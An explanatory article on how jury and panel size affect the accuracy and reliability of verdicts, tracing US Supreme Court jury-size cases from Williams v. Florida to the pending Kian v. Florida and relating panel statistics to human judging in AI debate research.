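# Jury and panel size and the reliability of collective verdicts

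## What does it mean for a panel's verdict to be reliable?

A panel is a group of people chosen to decide one question, usually on behalf of a much larger population. A jury is a panel in a court, traditionally with twelve members, though the US Supreme Court accepted juries of six in 1970. Developers of artificial intelligence also rely on small numbers of people, often one at a time, to judge which of two answers is better. When members are chosen at random, the verdict depends partly on chance. Lawyers, statisticians and psychologists have studied how much chance affects verdicts at different panel sizes.

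Suppose 60% of a country's adults would side with A over B once they had heard the arguments. Someone draws five of the country's adults at random, each votes after hearing the arguments, and the majority wins. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted 60% toward A, so the panel will side with B about one time in three.

The 60% is the support share, the fraction of the eligible population that would vote for a given side after hearing the case. It can differ a good deal from what an opinion poll would find beforehand. The population verdict is what the majority would decide if everyone eligible heard the case, here A. The match rate is the chance that a panel reaches the population verdict, here 68%. Repeat agreement is the chance that two separately drawn panels reach the same verdict on the same case. Here it is 57%, little better than the 50% chance that two tosses of a fair coin match.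 It is lower than the match rate because the second panel is as likely as the first to miss the population verdict. Both panels choose A 47% of the time, both choose B 10% of the time, and they disagree 43% of the time.

### Accuracy, reliability and representativeness

A verdict is accurate if it is right. A way of deciding is reliable if another panel, drawn in the same way and hearing the same case, would return the same verdict. People often confuse the two, and they are linked, because when two panels give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question with one right answer, one of them is wrong. But panels that agree can both be wrong. If a confident but mistaken eyewitness persuades nine out of ten people who hear the evidence, two panels of five deciding by majority would agree about 98% of the time, and nearly every panel would convict an innocent person.

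Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem concerns accuracy. According to the theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters rises.

A panel is representative if its members resemble the population in the respects that matter for the question, such as age, sex or opinion. In the example of the five adults, slightly over a third of panels split three to two for A, which is the population's own split. About a third choose A by four or five votes, which matches the population's verdict but overstates its support. The rest choose B. A panel can also differ greatly from the population and still vote as the population would. Five men, for example, will do so if men and women see the case alike. One reason to want representative panels anyway is that people may have a right to share in decisions that bind them,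 whether or not their presence changes the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this as a procedural concern, separate from whether a group tends to decide well.

### Facts and contested values

A criminal trial usually concerns a fact that was settled before the jury was chosen, such as whether the defendant fired the shot. A verdict is correct if it matches that fact, though nobody may ever be able to check whether it does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, all the available evidence taken together can be inconclusive, in which case even an ideal reading of it will sometimes lead to the wrong verdict. This limits how accurate juries can be.

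Because that fact exists, researchers can learn something about accuracy without discovering the truth in any single case. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2007) used a second verdict on each case, for instance from the trial judge, who had heard the same evidence, but did not treat the judge's verdict as the standard. If the jury and judge differ in 20 trials out of 100, at least 20 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, whoever made the mistakes. The true number may be much higher, since the same witness can mislead both.

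A contested value question is one on which informed people disagree because they value different things, so there is no agreed answer to check a verdict against. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives examples of questions one might put to two AI debaters, from the solution of a system of equations to which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. The policy question has factual parts, such as the effect on wages, but two people who accept the same forecasts can still rank the policies differently if one gives more weight to newcomers and the other to present residents. Spencer's reasoning doesn't work here, because two panels can return opposite answers without either being mistaken.

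Philosophers dispute whether such questions have right answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe the assumption that one alternative is objectively correct as the main metaphysical assumption behind results like Condorcet's, and many people doubt that it holds for moral and political choices. A weaker, constructivist view is that a society can itself create the standard by which decisions count as correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would be enough for the theorems, as long as the standard does not depend on who sits in the group or how the group decides.

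The population verdict passes that test because it is the same whichever five people turn up. We can therefore measure a panel against it even when there is no true answer, and Condorcet's mathematics still applies, with the support share replacing each voter's chance of being right. But a match rate of 68% on an immigration question is the chance that the panel decides as the whole population would, not the chance that it decides well. The target is also open to doubt because a headcount ignores how strongly people feel, so 60% with a mild preference for A outvote 40% who care enormously about B. Some apparent disagreement about values also comes from a loosely worded question. One member may be answering "which policy is best for me?" while another answers "which is best for everyone?", and clearer wording would remove that part of the variation without changing the panel's size.

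### Decision rules, and whether members confer

A decision rule sets how many votes a verdict requires, and the choice of rule matters even for a panel of five. The figures below are again based on the assumptions that A has a 60% support share and that members vote once without speaking to each other.

| Decision rule | Votes needed | Verdict for A | Verdict for B | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
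| Simple majority | 3 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Two thirds | 4 | 33.7% | 8.7% | 57.6% |
| Unanimity | 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 91.2% |

A stricter rule makes the minority side much less likely to win, but it also leads to frequent deadlock. A jury that cannot reach the agreement its rule requires is a hung jury. Real juries hang far less often than you would expect from the bottom row, because their members talk first and some change their votes.

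When members vote separately, each vote is a fresh reading of the case by a randomly drawn member. The votes may still share an error, for example if everyone heard the same misleading witness. This is a well-known difficulty for theorems about accuracy, but it matters less for a calculation of reliability, which holds the case fixed, so the support share already includes the witness's effect. Once members confer, however, one forceful speaker can move several votes, and the verdict of a five-member panel may reflect fewer than five independent opinions. Conferring also lets members pool what they noticed and recover points they missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually improves individual judgement while making members' judgements more alike, and adds that it can also spread misleading evidence or set off a cascade of opinion.

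### How AI debate works

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge votes for the better case. The judge is an ordinary person, not a court official. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than the judge. Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their answers, but this method fails when the rater cannot tell a good answer from a plausible bad one.

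Both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One suggested instruction is to reward the system that "said the most useful true thing". One side's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's answer. During training, a system debates copies of itself many times and learns from the verdicts. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of these debates. A few people's votes could therefore influence very many outcomes.

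Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passport services beforehand, or hear every consideration for and against each place. If both debaters are strong, each will steer towards the point most likely to win, so the single line of argument they pursue is evidence about the lines they did not. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical matter. Their own test involved no people. An image classifier given six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random,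 and 88.9% of the time when two debating programs chose them.

Later experiments used human judges, mostly on questions with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o debate over three rounds whether divisive factual claims were true or false, and the judge could question either side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments and found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

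Previous debate experiments had used one judge per debate, but Carro and colleagues also combined judges. When they counted separate votes by simple majority, groups went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 65.3%. In another condition, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The two methods can't be compared directly because the voting figures count group decisions and the discussion figures count individuals. The figures also don't measure reliability, because discussion can make separate groups more alike, or less alike, without changing average accuracy.

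### Why a value question raises the stakes

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that even someone who trusted debate to tell a cat from a dog could easily doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) added that without an independent source of truth, there is no way to measure whether a debate produced the correct answer. They also expected some disagreement about good and bad actions to persist even among people without biases who had unlimited knowledge and time to think.

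When informed people continue to disagree, the verdict depends more on which judges are drawn. On a factual question, a good debate should push the share of people who support the true answer towards 100%. If it reaches 90%, a single randomly drawn judge matches the population verdict 90% of the time. If informed people settle at 60% on a value question, a single judge disagrees with the population verdict 40% of the time, and a simple majority of five judges still does so 32% of the time. A better debate will not necessarily help, because the remaining disagreement does not come from a failure to understand.

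Several remedies that make sense for questions of fact also work differently for questions of value. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, and also giving more weight to people who judge better. A majority vote still makes sense for a value question because it brings the verdict closer to the population's. Giving more weight to better judges means that some people's values count more than others', as does giving more weight to confident judges. Researchers who design human supervision of AI often set this problem aside. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks in its research agenda whether pooling several people's ratings improves them, but AISI's *Cognitive Science* assumes that every AI output has a quality that is knowable in theory. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, however, lists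 plural and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

The support share also depends on how the debate is run. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, so they could record which side won but not whether the verdict was correct. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage. The judge was an AI model, so the size of the effect may differ for people. But a format that favours one speaker would shift the support share for every panel that heard the same debate, and drawing more judges would not correct the shift.

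Adding judges would not correct a poor choice of population either. For their human experiments in 2026, Carro and colleagues recruited through the online platform Prolific and accepted only people whose first language was English. That restriction is reasonable when the questions have known answers. On a contested value question, larger panels from the same pool would reproduce the pool's majority view more consistently, but they would come no closer to the majority view of a wider public that disagreed with the pool.

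## Why did the US Supreme Court accept six jurors, and why is it looking again?

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution promises criminal defendants a trial "by an impartial jury" but gives no number of jurors. For most of its history, the US Supreme Court took "jury" to mean the jury of English common law, twelve people who all had to agree. In *Thompson v. Utah* (1898), the justices threw out a conviction for stealing a calf because Utah had used a jury of eight. In *Patton v. United States* (1930), they described the number as "not open to question", a phrase Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted in his dissent when the Court declined to hear *Cunningham v. Florida* (2024).

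Until 1968 the Sixth Amendment's jury right bound only the federal government. That year, in *Duncan v. Louisiana*, the Court extended it to state trials for serious crimes. This created a problem for states with smaller juries, such as Florida, which had used six jurors in all but capital cases since 1877. If the right required twelve jurors, Florida would have to change how it tried nearly every felony.

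### *Williams v. Florida* and the functional test

Florida prosecuted Johnny Williams for robbery. He asked for twelve jurors, but the trial judge refused, and six jurors convicted him. He received a life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 1970. Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion, began with the history of the jury and found no good reason for requiring twelve members. English juries had settled at twelve by about the fourteenth century, and later writers justified the number by pointing to the twelve apostles or the twelve tribes of Israel. White called it a historical accident that had nothing to do with the purposes of a jury.

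White accepted that the framers of the Constitution probably expected juries of twelve, but he did not think that expectation amounted to a requirement. James Madison's draft of the amendment had mentioned unanimity and the other "accustomed requisites" of a jury, and Congress removed those words. White thought this could mean that everyone took such features for granted, or that Congress preferred not to fix them. He concluded that the Court should ask what a jury is for, and whether having twelve members serves that purpose.

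White argued that a jury puts the common sense of ordinary people between the accused and the government, and makes members of the community share responsibility for the verdict. He thought a jury must therefore be large enough to deliberate as a group, resist outside intimidation and have a fair chance of representing a cross-section of the community. He saw little reason to think that six people would do any of this worse than twelve, particularly if all six had to agree. Under this test, called functional equivalence, a smaller jury is acceptable if it does a jury's work as well as twelve people do. The test compares smaller juries with a jury of twelve, without assessing how well twelve people do the job.

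White also wrote that a jury's reliability as a factfinder hardly seemed likely to depend on its size. By reliability he meant accuracy, and he did not consider whether a second jury of six would agree with the first.

His other argument about results was that a jury of twelve helps both sides. The defendant has more chances of finding a juror who will hold out for acquittal, but the prosecution also has more chances of finding one who will hold out for conviction. White conceded in a footnote that these advantages are not quite equal, since a hung jury leaves the defendant unconvicted and the prosecution may eventually give up. He agreed that a jury of 100 would favour defendants more than a jury of twelve would, but thought the difference between twelve and six too slight to matter.

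Seven justices accepted the jury of six. Thurgood Marshall dissented on that point because he thought the Court had already settled it in *Thompson*. Two of the seven, Hugo Black and William Douglas, would still have reversed the conviction because they objected to a separate Florida rule that made defendants give prosecutors advance notice of an alibi. The vote to uphold the conviction was five to three, with Harry Blackmun, who had joined the Court that month, taking no part. Only five of the seven supported the functional test. John Marshall Harlan, with Potter Stewart largely agreeing, thought that the Sixth Amendment did require twelve jurors but that states did not have to follow every detail of the federal right. Harlan accused the majority of weakening the right in federal courts to avoid constraining the states.

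### The six sources in footnote 48

White backed his reasoning with one claim about evidence, that the few existing experiments, mostly in civil cases, showed "no discernible difference" between the results of the two jury sizes. Footnote 48 of the opinion cites six publications to support this. Hans Zeisel, a jury researcher at the University of Chicago, examined them in *…And Then There Were None* (1971) and found no experiment in the usual scientific sense.

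The first was a 1968 article in the *Gonzaga Law Review* by Lloyd Wiehl, a judge. Wiehl endorsed the legal writer Charles Joiner's opinion that one could easily argue that six people would deliberate as well as twelve. Joiner had given no data to support this.

The second, by the federal judge Edward Tamm (1962), proposed a constitutional amendment to allow civil juries of five. Tamm had presided over trials in Washington, DC, in which juries of five set the price of land that the government was taking, and he thought they had worked well. He had no matching set of twelve-juror trials to compare them with.

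The third source, Cronin's 1958 article in a Boston lawyers' journal, described a Massachusetts scheme that let a district court try civil cases with six jurors. It reported the impressions of people who worked there, including a court clerk who thought the verdicts were about the same as those of ordinary juries. The fourth source, also from 1958, was a short notice about the same scheme in the *Journal of the American Judicature Society*, so it added no new evidence.

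White introduced the last two sources only with "see also". An American Bar Association bulletin of 1966 described a test of six-member juries in New Jersey and focused mainly on saving time and money. Phillips, writing in the *Connecticut Bar Journal* in 1956, argued for juries of six in all cases because they would cost less.

The footnote therefore rests on one borrowed opinion, one judge's satisfaction with juries of five, one set of courthouse impressions counted twice, and two articles largely about cost. Detecting a difference would have required giving the same case to juries of both sizes or randomly assigning comparable cases to them, and nobody had done either. Even a careful comparison of overall results could have missed an important difference, because two courts can convict the same share of defendants while disagreeing about which ones to convict. The sources were consistent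 with White's conclusion, but equally consistent with a large difference that no clerk or judge could have noticed.

### Civil juries and a closer vote

Three years later, in *Colgrove v. Battin* (1973), the Court considered a Montana federal court's local rule setting civil juries at six. The Seventh Amendment, which covers civil suits, says that the right to a jury trial "shall be preserved", which is a stronger reason to look at past practice than anything in the Sixth. Justice William Brennan nevertheless held, for a majority of five, that the amendment preserves the right to a jury in certain kinds of suit and leaves details such as the jury's size open. He also cited four new studies as "convincing empirical evidence" that White had been right that juries of six and twelve reach similar results.

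Two of the four dissenters, Douglas and Lewis Powell, argued that the Montana rule conflicted with the federal rules of civil procedure, without deciding the constitutional question. Marshall, joined by Stewart, addressed the Constitution. He accepted that twelve was an accident, but argued that six, three and one were no less arbitrary. He thought that if the Court had to draw a line, it should keep the historical one, because otherwise the justices would be making up the Constitution as they went along. His 1973 dissent anticipated the argument that Gorsuch and others later used against *Williams*.

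### Five jurors are too few

In *Williams*, the Court said that six jurors was above the minimum but did not say what the minimum was. The next case came from Georgia, where in November 1973 Claude Ballew was managing an Atlanta cinema that showed the pornographic film *Behind the Green Door*. A jury of five deliberated for 38 minutes and convicted him on two counts of distributing obscene material. The trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine on each count, with the prison terms to be suspended if he paid the fines. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), Georgia's lawyers argued that if six was above the minimum, five could not be below it, because there is no whole number between them.

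All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction, but for different reasons. Only John Paul Stevens fully joined Blackmun's leading opinion. Brennan, Stewart and Marshall accepted its conclusion about juries, which gave that point five votes, but thought Georgia could not retry Ballew at all because its obscenity law was unconstitutional. White concurred in a single sentence, saying that fewer than six people could not represent the community. Powell, Chief Justice Warren Burger and William Rehnquist agreed only that Ballew should win.

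Blackmun's footnote 10 lists nineteen publications on jury size, most of them written in response to *Williams* and *Colgrove*. He concluded from this research that smaller groups are less likely to include someone who makes a critical contribution or remembers an important piece of evidence. Memory mattered because most courts did not let jurors take notes. He also concluded that members' prejudices are less likely to cancel out in smaller groups. He used a statistical model by Nagel and Neef to argue that shrinking the jury raises the risk of convicting innocent people, and sampling arithmetic to show that small juries often include nobody from a minority group. He said that the studies that had found no difference between larger and smaller juries, including those Brennan had relied on in *Colgrove*, had flaws that could have hidden one.

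Georgia could offer only savings in money and time to offset these risks, and Blackmun thought that moving from six jurors to five would save very little. He concluded that a jury of five seriously impairs the functions White had described. In the same passage he reaffirmed *Williams* and admitted he could see no clear line between six members and five.

The reasoning in *Ballew* is puzzling because most of the research that Blackmun cited compared six jurors with twelve. If that research showed that six people do a jury's work markedly worse than twelve, it was evidence that the Court had been wrong in *Williams*; otherwise, it gave little reason to reject five.

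A possible defence is that Blackmun read the research as showing that a jury gets worse with each juror removed. On that reading, five jurors are worse than six, and a court bound by a precedent accepting six can still refuse to allow fewer. The inference is reasonable, but it makes the loss from six to five small compared with the loss from twelve to six, which the Court had already tolerated. It also cannot show at what point the loss becomes unconstitutional. The line at six therefore came from the precedent, and the research explained only why the Court was unwilling to lower it.

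Striking down juries of five also changed almost nothing in practice. Only one court in Georgia seems to have used fewer than six jurors, and the state had raised that court's juries to six in 1976, before the Supreme Court heard the case. Overruling *Williams* would have upset criminal trials in Florida and elsewhere, and put civil juries in the federal courts in doubt.

Powell reached the same result with a shorter argument. He wrote that the line between five and six was hard to justify, but that "a line has to be drawn somewhere" if jury trial was to keep its substance. He doubted the wisdom of relying on "numerology derived from statistical studies" and pointed out that the studies had not been tested in court, where an opposing lawyer could have questioned their methods. He also rejected Blackmun's assumption that the jury right must be identical in state and federal courts.

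Powell's complaint about testing has some force. An appeal court hears no witnesses, so a justice who reads nineteen publications in chambers has no opposing expert to explain what is wrong with them. But the complaint applied at least as well to footnote 48, which the Court had used to make juries smaller. Blackmun replied similarly that the studies were the only basis for a decision "besides judicial hunch", and that Burger had not objected to empirical evidence when the Court used it in *Williams* to approve six jurors, nor had Rehnquist in *Colgrove*. Powell also argued that a line had to be drawn somewhere, but once a court has given up the historical number, that is not a reason to draw it between five and six, and he gave no other.

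### Six jurors must be unanimous

In *Burch v. Louisiana* (1979), another obscenity case, a jury of six had convicted by five votes to one, as Louisiana law allowed. The Court held, with no justice disagreeing, that a jury of six must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Rehnquist, writing for the Court, admitted that it had already departed from the historical jury and now had to draw lines. He gave little weight to research and relied mainly on what the states did. Of the states that used six jurors for serious crimes, only two let them convict without unanimity, and Rehnquist used this near-consensus as a guide to where to draw the line.

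The result fitted poorly with the Court's other decisions. In 1972, in *Johnson v. Louisiana* and *Apodaca v. Oregon*, it had let states convict people on the votes of nine or ten jurors out of twelve. A state could therefore convict with three quarters of a twelve-person jury but not with five sixths of a six-person jury. One can defend this by saying, as White had hinted in 1970, that six jurors must be unanimous, so that a state may give up numbers or unanimity but not both. That compromise is plausible, but the Court had no measurement showing that a unanimous six and a nine-to-three twelve protect a defendant about equally.

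### The turn to history

The law stayed roughly there for four decades. It began to change because the Court reversed its position on the other half of the common-law rule, unanimity. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), Evangelisto Ramos was serving life without parole for murder after a jury convicted him by ten votes to two. The Court held, six to three, that the Sixth Amendment requires a unanimous verdict for a serious crime in both state and federal courts. Clarence Thomas, one of the six, reached that result on different constitutional grounds.

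Gorsuch's method mattered as much as his result. He asked what "trial by an impartial jury" meant when the states ratified the amendment, and consulted the common law, the practice of the early states and the treatises written soon afterwards. All three pointed to unanimity. In *Apodaca* four justices had instead asked whether unanimity served a useful function in modern society. Gorsuch thought they had given too little weight to its benefits, but his main objection was that judges should not weigh them at all. White had read Congress's deletion of Madison's "accustomed requisites" as a reason for doubt, but Gorsuch thought Congress might have considered the words unnecessary.

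The same method supports a requirement of twelve jurors, because the sources that describe unanimity generally describe twelve jurors too. Gorsuch quoted an old statement of the rule: "A verdict, taken from eleven, was no verdict at all." Samuel Alito, dissenting, observed that *Williams* used the same kind of analysis as *Apodaca*, so rejecting *Apodaca* had put *Williams* in doubt. The Court did not overrule *Williams* in 2020, but defence lawyers now had a reason to ask it to.

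The Court hears a case if at least four of the nine justices want to, and for several years there were not enough votes. In 2022 it declined to hear *Khorrami v. Arizona*, in which a jury of eight had convicted the defendant. Gorsuch dissented, writing that *Williams* "was wrong the day it was decided", and Brett Kavanaugh noted that he would have heard the case. Two years later the Court declined to hear *Cunningham*, in which a Florida court had sent Natoya Cunningham to prison for eight years on the verdict of six jurors. Only Gorsuch dissented, writing that Florida did what the Constitution forbids "because of us".

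In these dissents Gorsuch cited the research as well as the history. He used the research only to show that the Court had erred in *Williams* even by its own standard, because it had relied on what he called "bad social science". His argument for twelve jurors rests on the history, so it would stand even if the research had found no difference between juries of six and twelve.

In the federal case *Parada v. United States*, four defendants asked the Court to overrule *Williams*. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025), the Justice Department urged the justices not to take the case. They declined it on 12 January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Parada v. United States* page. Three days earlier, lawyers for a Florida chiropractor had filed a petition raising the same question.

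### *Kian v. Florida*

Hamed Kian practised in Jupiter, Florida, until state officials suspended his licence in 2021 while they investigated allegations of sexual misconduct, according to The New Republic. Florida then charged him with five counts of practising with a suspended licence, each a felony carrying up to five years in prison. Reason's *The Founders Revered the Right to Trial by Jury* (2026) explains that Florida law requires twelve jurors in capital cases and six in all others, so six people tried Kian. They convicted him, and he was sentenced to prison. A state appeal court affirmed the conviction without a written opinion. Kian had no right to appeal to Florida's supreme court, so he asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case.

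Florida at first waived its right to respond to Kian's petition, but the justices asked for a response and agreed on 15 June 2026 to hear the case. The question in the Supreme Court's *Kian v. Florida* (2026) notice concerns the right to "a trial by a 12-person jury" for a defendant facing a serious felony charge. ABC News' *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (2026) lists six states that use smaller juries in some serious criminal cases: Arizona, Connecticut, Florida, Indiana, Massachusetts and Utah.

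Kian's main argument, in Waxman, Petillo and colleagues' *Brief for Petitioner* (2026), follows Gorsuch's method in *Ramos* step by step. English writers from Edward Coke in 1628 to William Blackstone in the 1760s defined the criminal jury as twelve people. Courts in the early states, from Pennsylvania to Alabama, and later those of Georgia, Ohio, New York and Missouri, treated the number as part of the right, as did the Supreme Court from *Thompson* onwards. If the Sixth Amendment means what the public understood it to mean in 1791, Kian should have had twelve jurors, and *Duncan* makes the rule binding on Florida. Kian's lawyers also argue that the Court effectively overruled *Williams* in *Ramos*, and they ask the justices to overrule it openly if they disagree.

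The fallback argument is that juries of six fail even White's functional test. The *Brief for Petitioner* supports this with Blackmun's opinion in *Ballew* and later research. It quotes a 2025 law review article by Wanling Su and Rahul Goravara, which says that juries of six "produce more volatile verdicts", deliberate less well and are much less likely to include minority voices. Volatility concerns reliability in the strict sense, which White did not consider in 1970. The brief also says that smaller juries make wrongful convictions more likely. That claim is about accuracy and needs separate evidence, because verdicts can be volatile without favouring either side.

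Twelve scholars argued against small juries in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2025), filed in an earlier Florida case. They included Shari Diamond, Richard Lempert and Michael Saks, whose work Blackmun had cited in 1978. Most of the same group filed again in Kian's case in August 2026. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a public-interest law group, also combined the history with the research on jury size in its brief for Kian. These briefs were written to advocate a position, and the researchers who helped write them have argued against *Williams* for half a century. That does not make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to look at the studies themselves.

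In its Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed before the Court took the case, Florida argued that the justices had decided *Williams* correctly and that an appeal to history would require too much. Common-law jurors were men, generally had to own property, and came from the neighbourhood of the crime. Nobody now thinks the Constitution requires all of this, so anyone who relies on history needs a way to tell the jury's essential features from the incidental ones. White's functional test was an attempt to provide one.

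Kian's side has an answer for some of these features. Later constitutional amendments guaranteed equal protection and gave women the vote, which helps explain why juries no longer consist only of property-owning men, but no amendment has changed the number of jurors. This answer does not cover every old practice, though. The Court would still have to explain why twelve belongs to the meaning of the word "jury" while a requirement that jurors live near the scene, for example, does not. Under *Ramos*, the explanation would presumably be that writers of the time treated twelve jurors and unanimity as part of what made a verdict valid.

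The third part concerns the consequences. The Florida Attorney General estimated that about 5,000 Florida convictions were still on direct appeal and noted that five other states would face the same difficulty. The disruption from *Ramos* was smaller because only Louisiana and Oregon still allowed split verdicts when the Court decided it. In that case Gorsuch wrote that the burden of retrying some defendants could not outweigh a constitutional right, and Kavanaugh considered that burden small enough to accept. The Court later limited the disruption in *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021) by refusing to let prisoners whose appeals had ended use *Ramos* to reopen their cases in federal court. If it treated a ruling for Kian the same way, most older convictions by six jurors would stand, and the 5,000 would probably be most of the Florida convictions affected.

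The federal government also has a stake, although federal criminal trials normally use twelve jurors. A federal rule lets a judge accept a verdict from eleven if one juror has to leave during deliberations. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), in an unrelated case, described a jury of eleven as constitutional under *Williams*. A strict historical ruling that eleven jurors cannot give a verdict would threaten that practice.

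The Supreme Court's docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026) shows broad interest in the case. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Innocence Project and the libertarian Cato Institute filed briefs in August, by the deadline for Kian's supporters. Florida filed its main brief on 28 September. Two groups of thirteen states each, one led by Arizona and the other by Montana, filed briefs on 5 October, as did the United States. The docket does not list which side the federal brief supports. The filing date strongly suggests that it supports Florida, because the Court's rules give a party's supporters a week after that party files, and briefs supporting neither side are due with those supporting the petitioner. On 9 November the Court granted the federal government's request to take part in the oral argument, which is scheduled for 13 January 2027.

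### What a ruling from history would leave unanswered

If Kian wins on history, every state will have to use twelve jurors for serious crimes, whatever the research shows. The justices would not need to decide whether White was wrong about "no discernible difference" or whether Blackmun read the later studies correctly. *Ballew* and *Burch* would lose most of their practical importance, and criminal courts would no longer need to decide whether five jurors are worse than six. The ruling also would not show that twelve is enough. Common-law judges did not choose the number by measuring how often two juries of twelve agree, and the historical argument would be just as strong if such juries often disagreed.

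A ruling based on history in a criminal case would leave civil juries in an odd position. Brennan's opinion in *Colgrove* relies on the separate wording of the Seventh Amendment and on the claim that juries of six and twelve reach the same results. The ruling would not directly undermine either argument, so federal courts could keep trying civil cases with six jurors, relying partly on a claim that the Court had stopped using in criminal cases.

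A victory for Florida might not settle the question about the evidence either. The Court could keep *Williams* because it is an old precedent and thousands of convictions depend on it, while still thinking that White's footnote was poor. Only a decision on Kian's fallback argument would require the justices to say what the studies show. They would then need a standard for how much worse a smaller jury may perform than a jury of twelve before it stops doing a jury's work, which neither White nor Blackmun supplied.

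## Do juries of six and twelve behave differently?

When the Supreme Court accepted juries of six in 1970, nobody had tested whether they reach the same verdicts as juries of twelve. Some researchers have since studied the records of real trials, in which the verdict mattered but no two juries heard the same case. Others have shown one staged trial to many groups of volunteers, known as mock juries, and compared the results. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, counted 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999, on topics from jury size to pretrial publicity, and about two thirds of them used mock juries. In a mock trial, researchers can change only the jury's size and can listen to the deliberations, which most US courts forbid in real cases. But nobody goes to prison or pays damages because of a mock verdict, and the typical experiment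 gave jurors only 30 minutes to decide.

### Court records from the early 1970s

The Institute of Judicial Administration compared more than 650 civil trials in New Jersey, some with six jurors and some with twelve. The plaintiffs' win rates differed by less than two percentage points. Justice Brennan relied on this study and three others in *Colgrove v. Battin*. Smith and Saks (2008), in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, write that Justice White had already cited it in footnote 48 of *Williams*, when it was still being planned.

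Lawyers in New Jersey could choose the size of the jury. In *Six-Member and Twelve-Member Juries*, Mills (1973) pointed to strong evidence that they asked for twelve when the issues were complex or the potential damages large. This makes the similar results for juries of six and twelve hard to interpret, because if juries of twelve favored plaintiffs more but lawyers sent them claims that were harder to win, the two effects could cancel out.

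Other comparisons in the New Jersey records have the same weakness. Juries of twelve deliberated for 1.8 hours on average and juries of six for 1.2 hours. A verdict required only five sixths of the jurors to agree, and 45% of the juries of twelve returned split verdicts, compared with 20% of the juries of six. Twelve people are less likely than six to agree completely, so size probably explains some of that gap, but harder cases would also produce longer deliberations and more split verdicts.

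Mills also compared civil trials in Michigan before and after its courts moved from twelve jurors to six. Lawyers' choice of jury size could not affect this comparison, but other changes between the two periods could, including changes in the kinds of claim that reached a jury.

Even perfectly matched sets of cases would not have settled the matter, because an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change. In the 1950s Zeisel and his Chicago colleague Harry Kalven asked trial judges how they would have decided cases that juries had just tried. In civil cases, according to Justice Blackmun's opinion in *Ballew v. Georgia*, the judges favoured the plaintiff 57% of the time and the juries 59%. Yet they disagreed in 22% of the cases. Juries must therefore have favoured the plaintiff when the judge favoured the defendant in 12% of cases, and done the reverse in 10%.

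Juries of six and twelve could disagree just as often without the New Jersey or Michigan totals showing it. Blackmun found a hint of this in a comparison of civil trials whose investigator had concluded that damages did not depend on jury size. Awards varied more among juries of six, with a standard deviation of $58,335, compared with $24,834 for juries of twelve. Smaller juries would produce a wider spread if they were less reliable, but the juries had heard different cases, and a few very large claims that happened to go to juries of six could explain much of the gap.

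### One trial shown to many juries

Kessler (1973), in *An Empirical Study of Six and Twelve-Member Jury Decision-Making Processes*, avoided these problems by showing every jury the same trial. In 1972 Kessler filmed a mock trial in Michigan about a real accident, in which a motorist swerved to avoid a car leaving a driveway and hit a tree. The two drivers played themselves, a doctor testified about the injuries, and law students acted as the lawyers. Kessler randomly assigned 144 students to eight juries of six and eight juries of twelve. Each jury watched the two-and-a-half-hour recording and deliberated, and five sixths of its members had to agree to reach a verdict.

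None of the sixteen juries found for the plaintiff. Six of the six-person juries and seven of the twelve-person juries found for the defendant, and the other three hung. Kessler found no significant difference between the two sizes in verdicts, deliberation time or the number of issues discussed, and warned against generalising from so few student juries and a single case. Brennan nevertheless included the experiment among his four studies.

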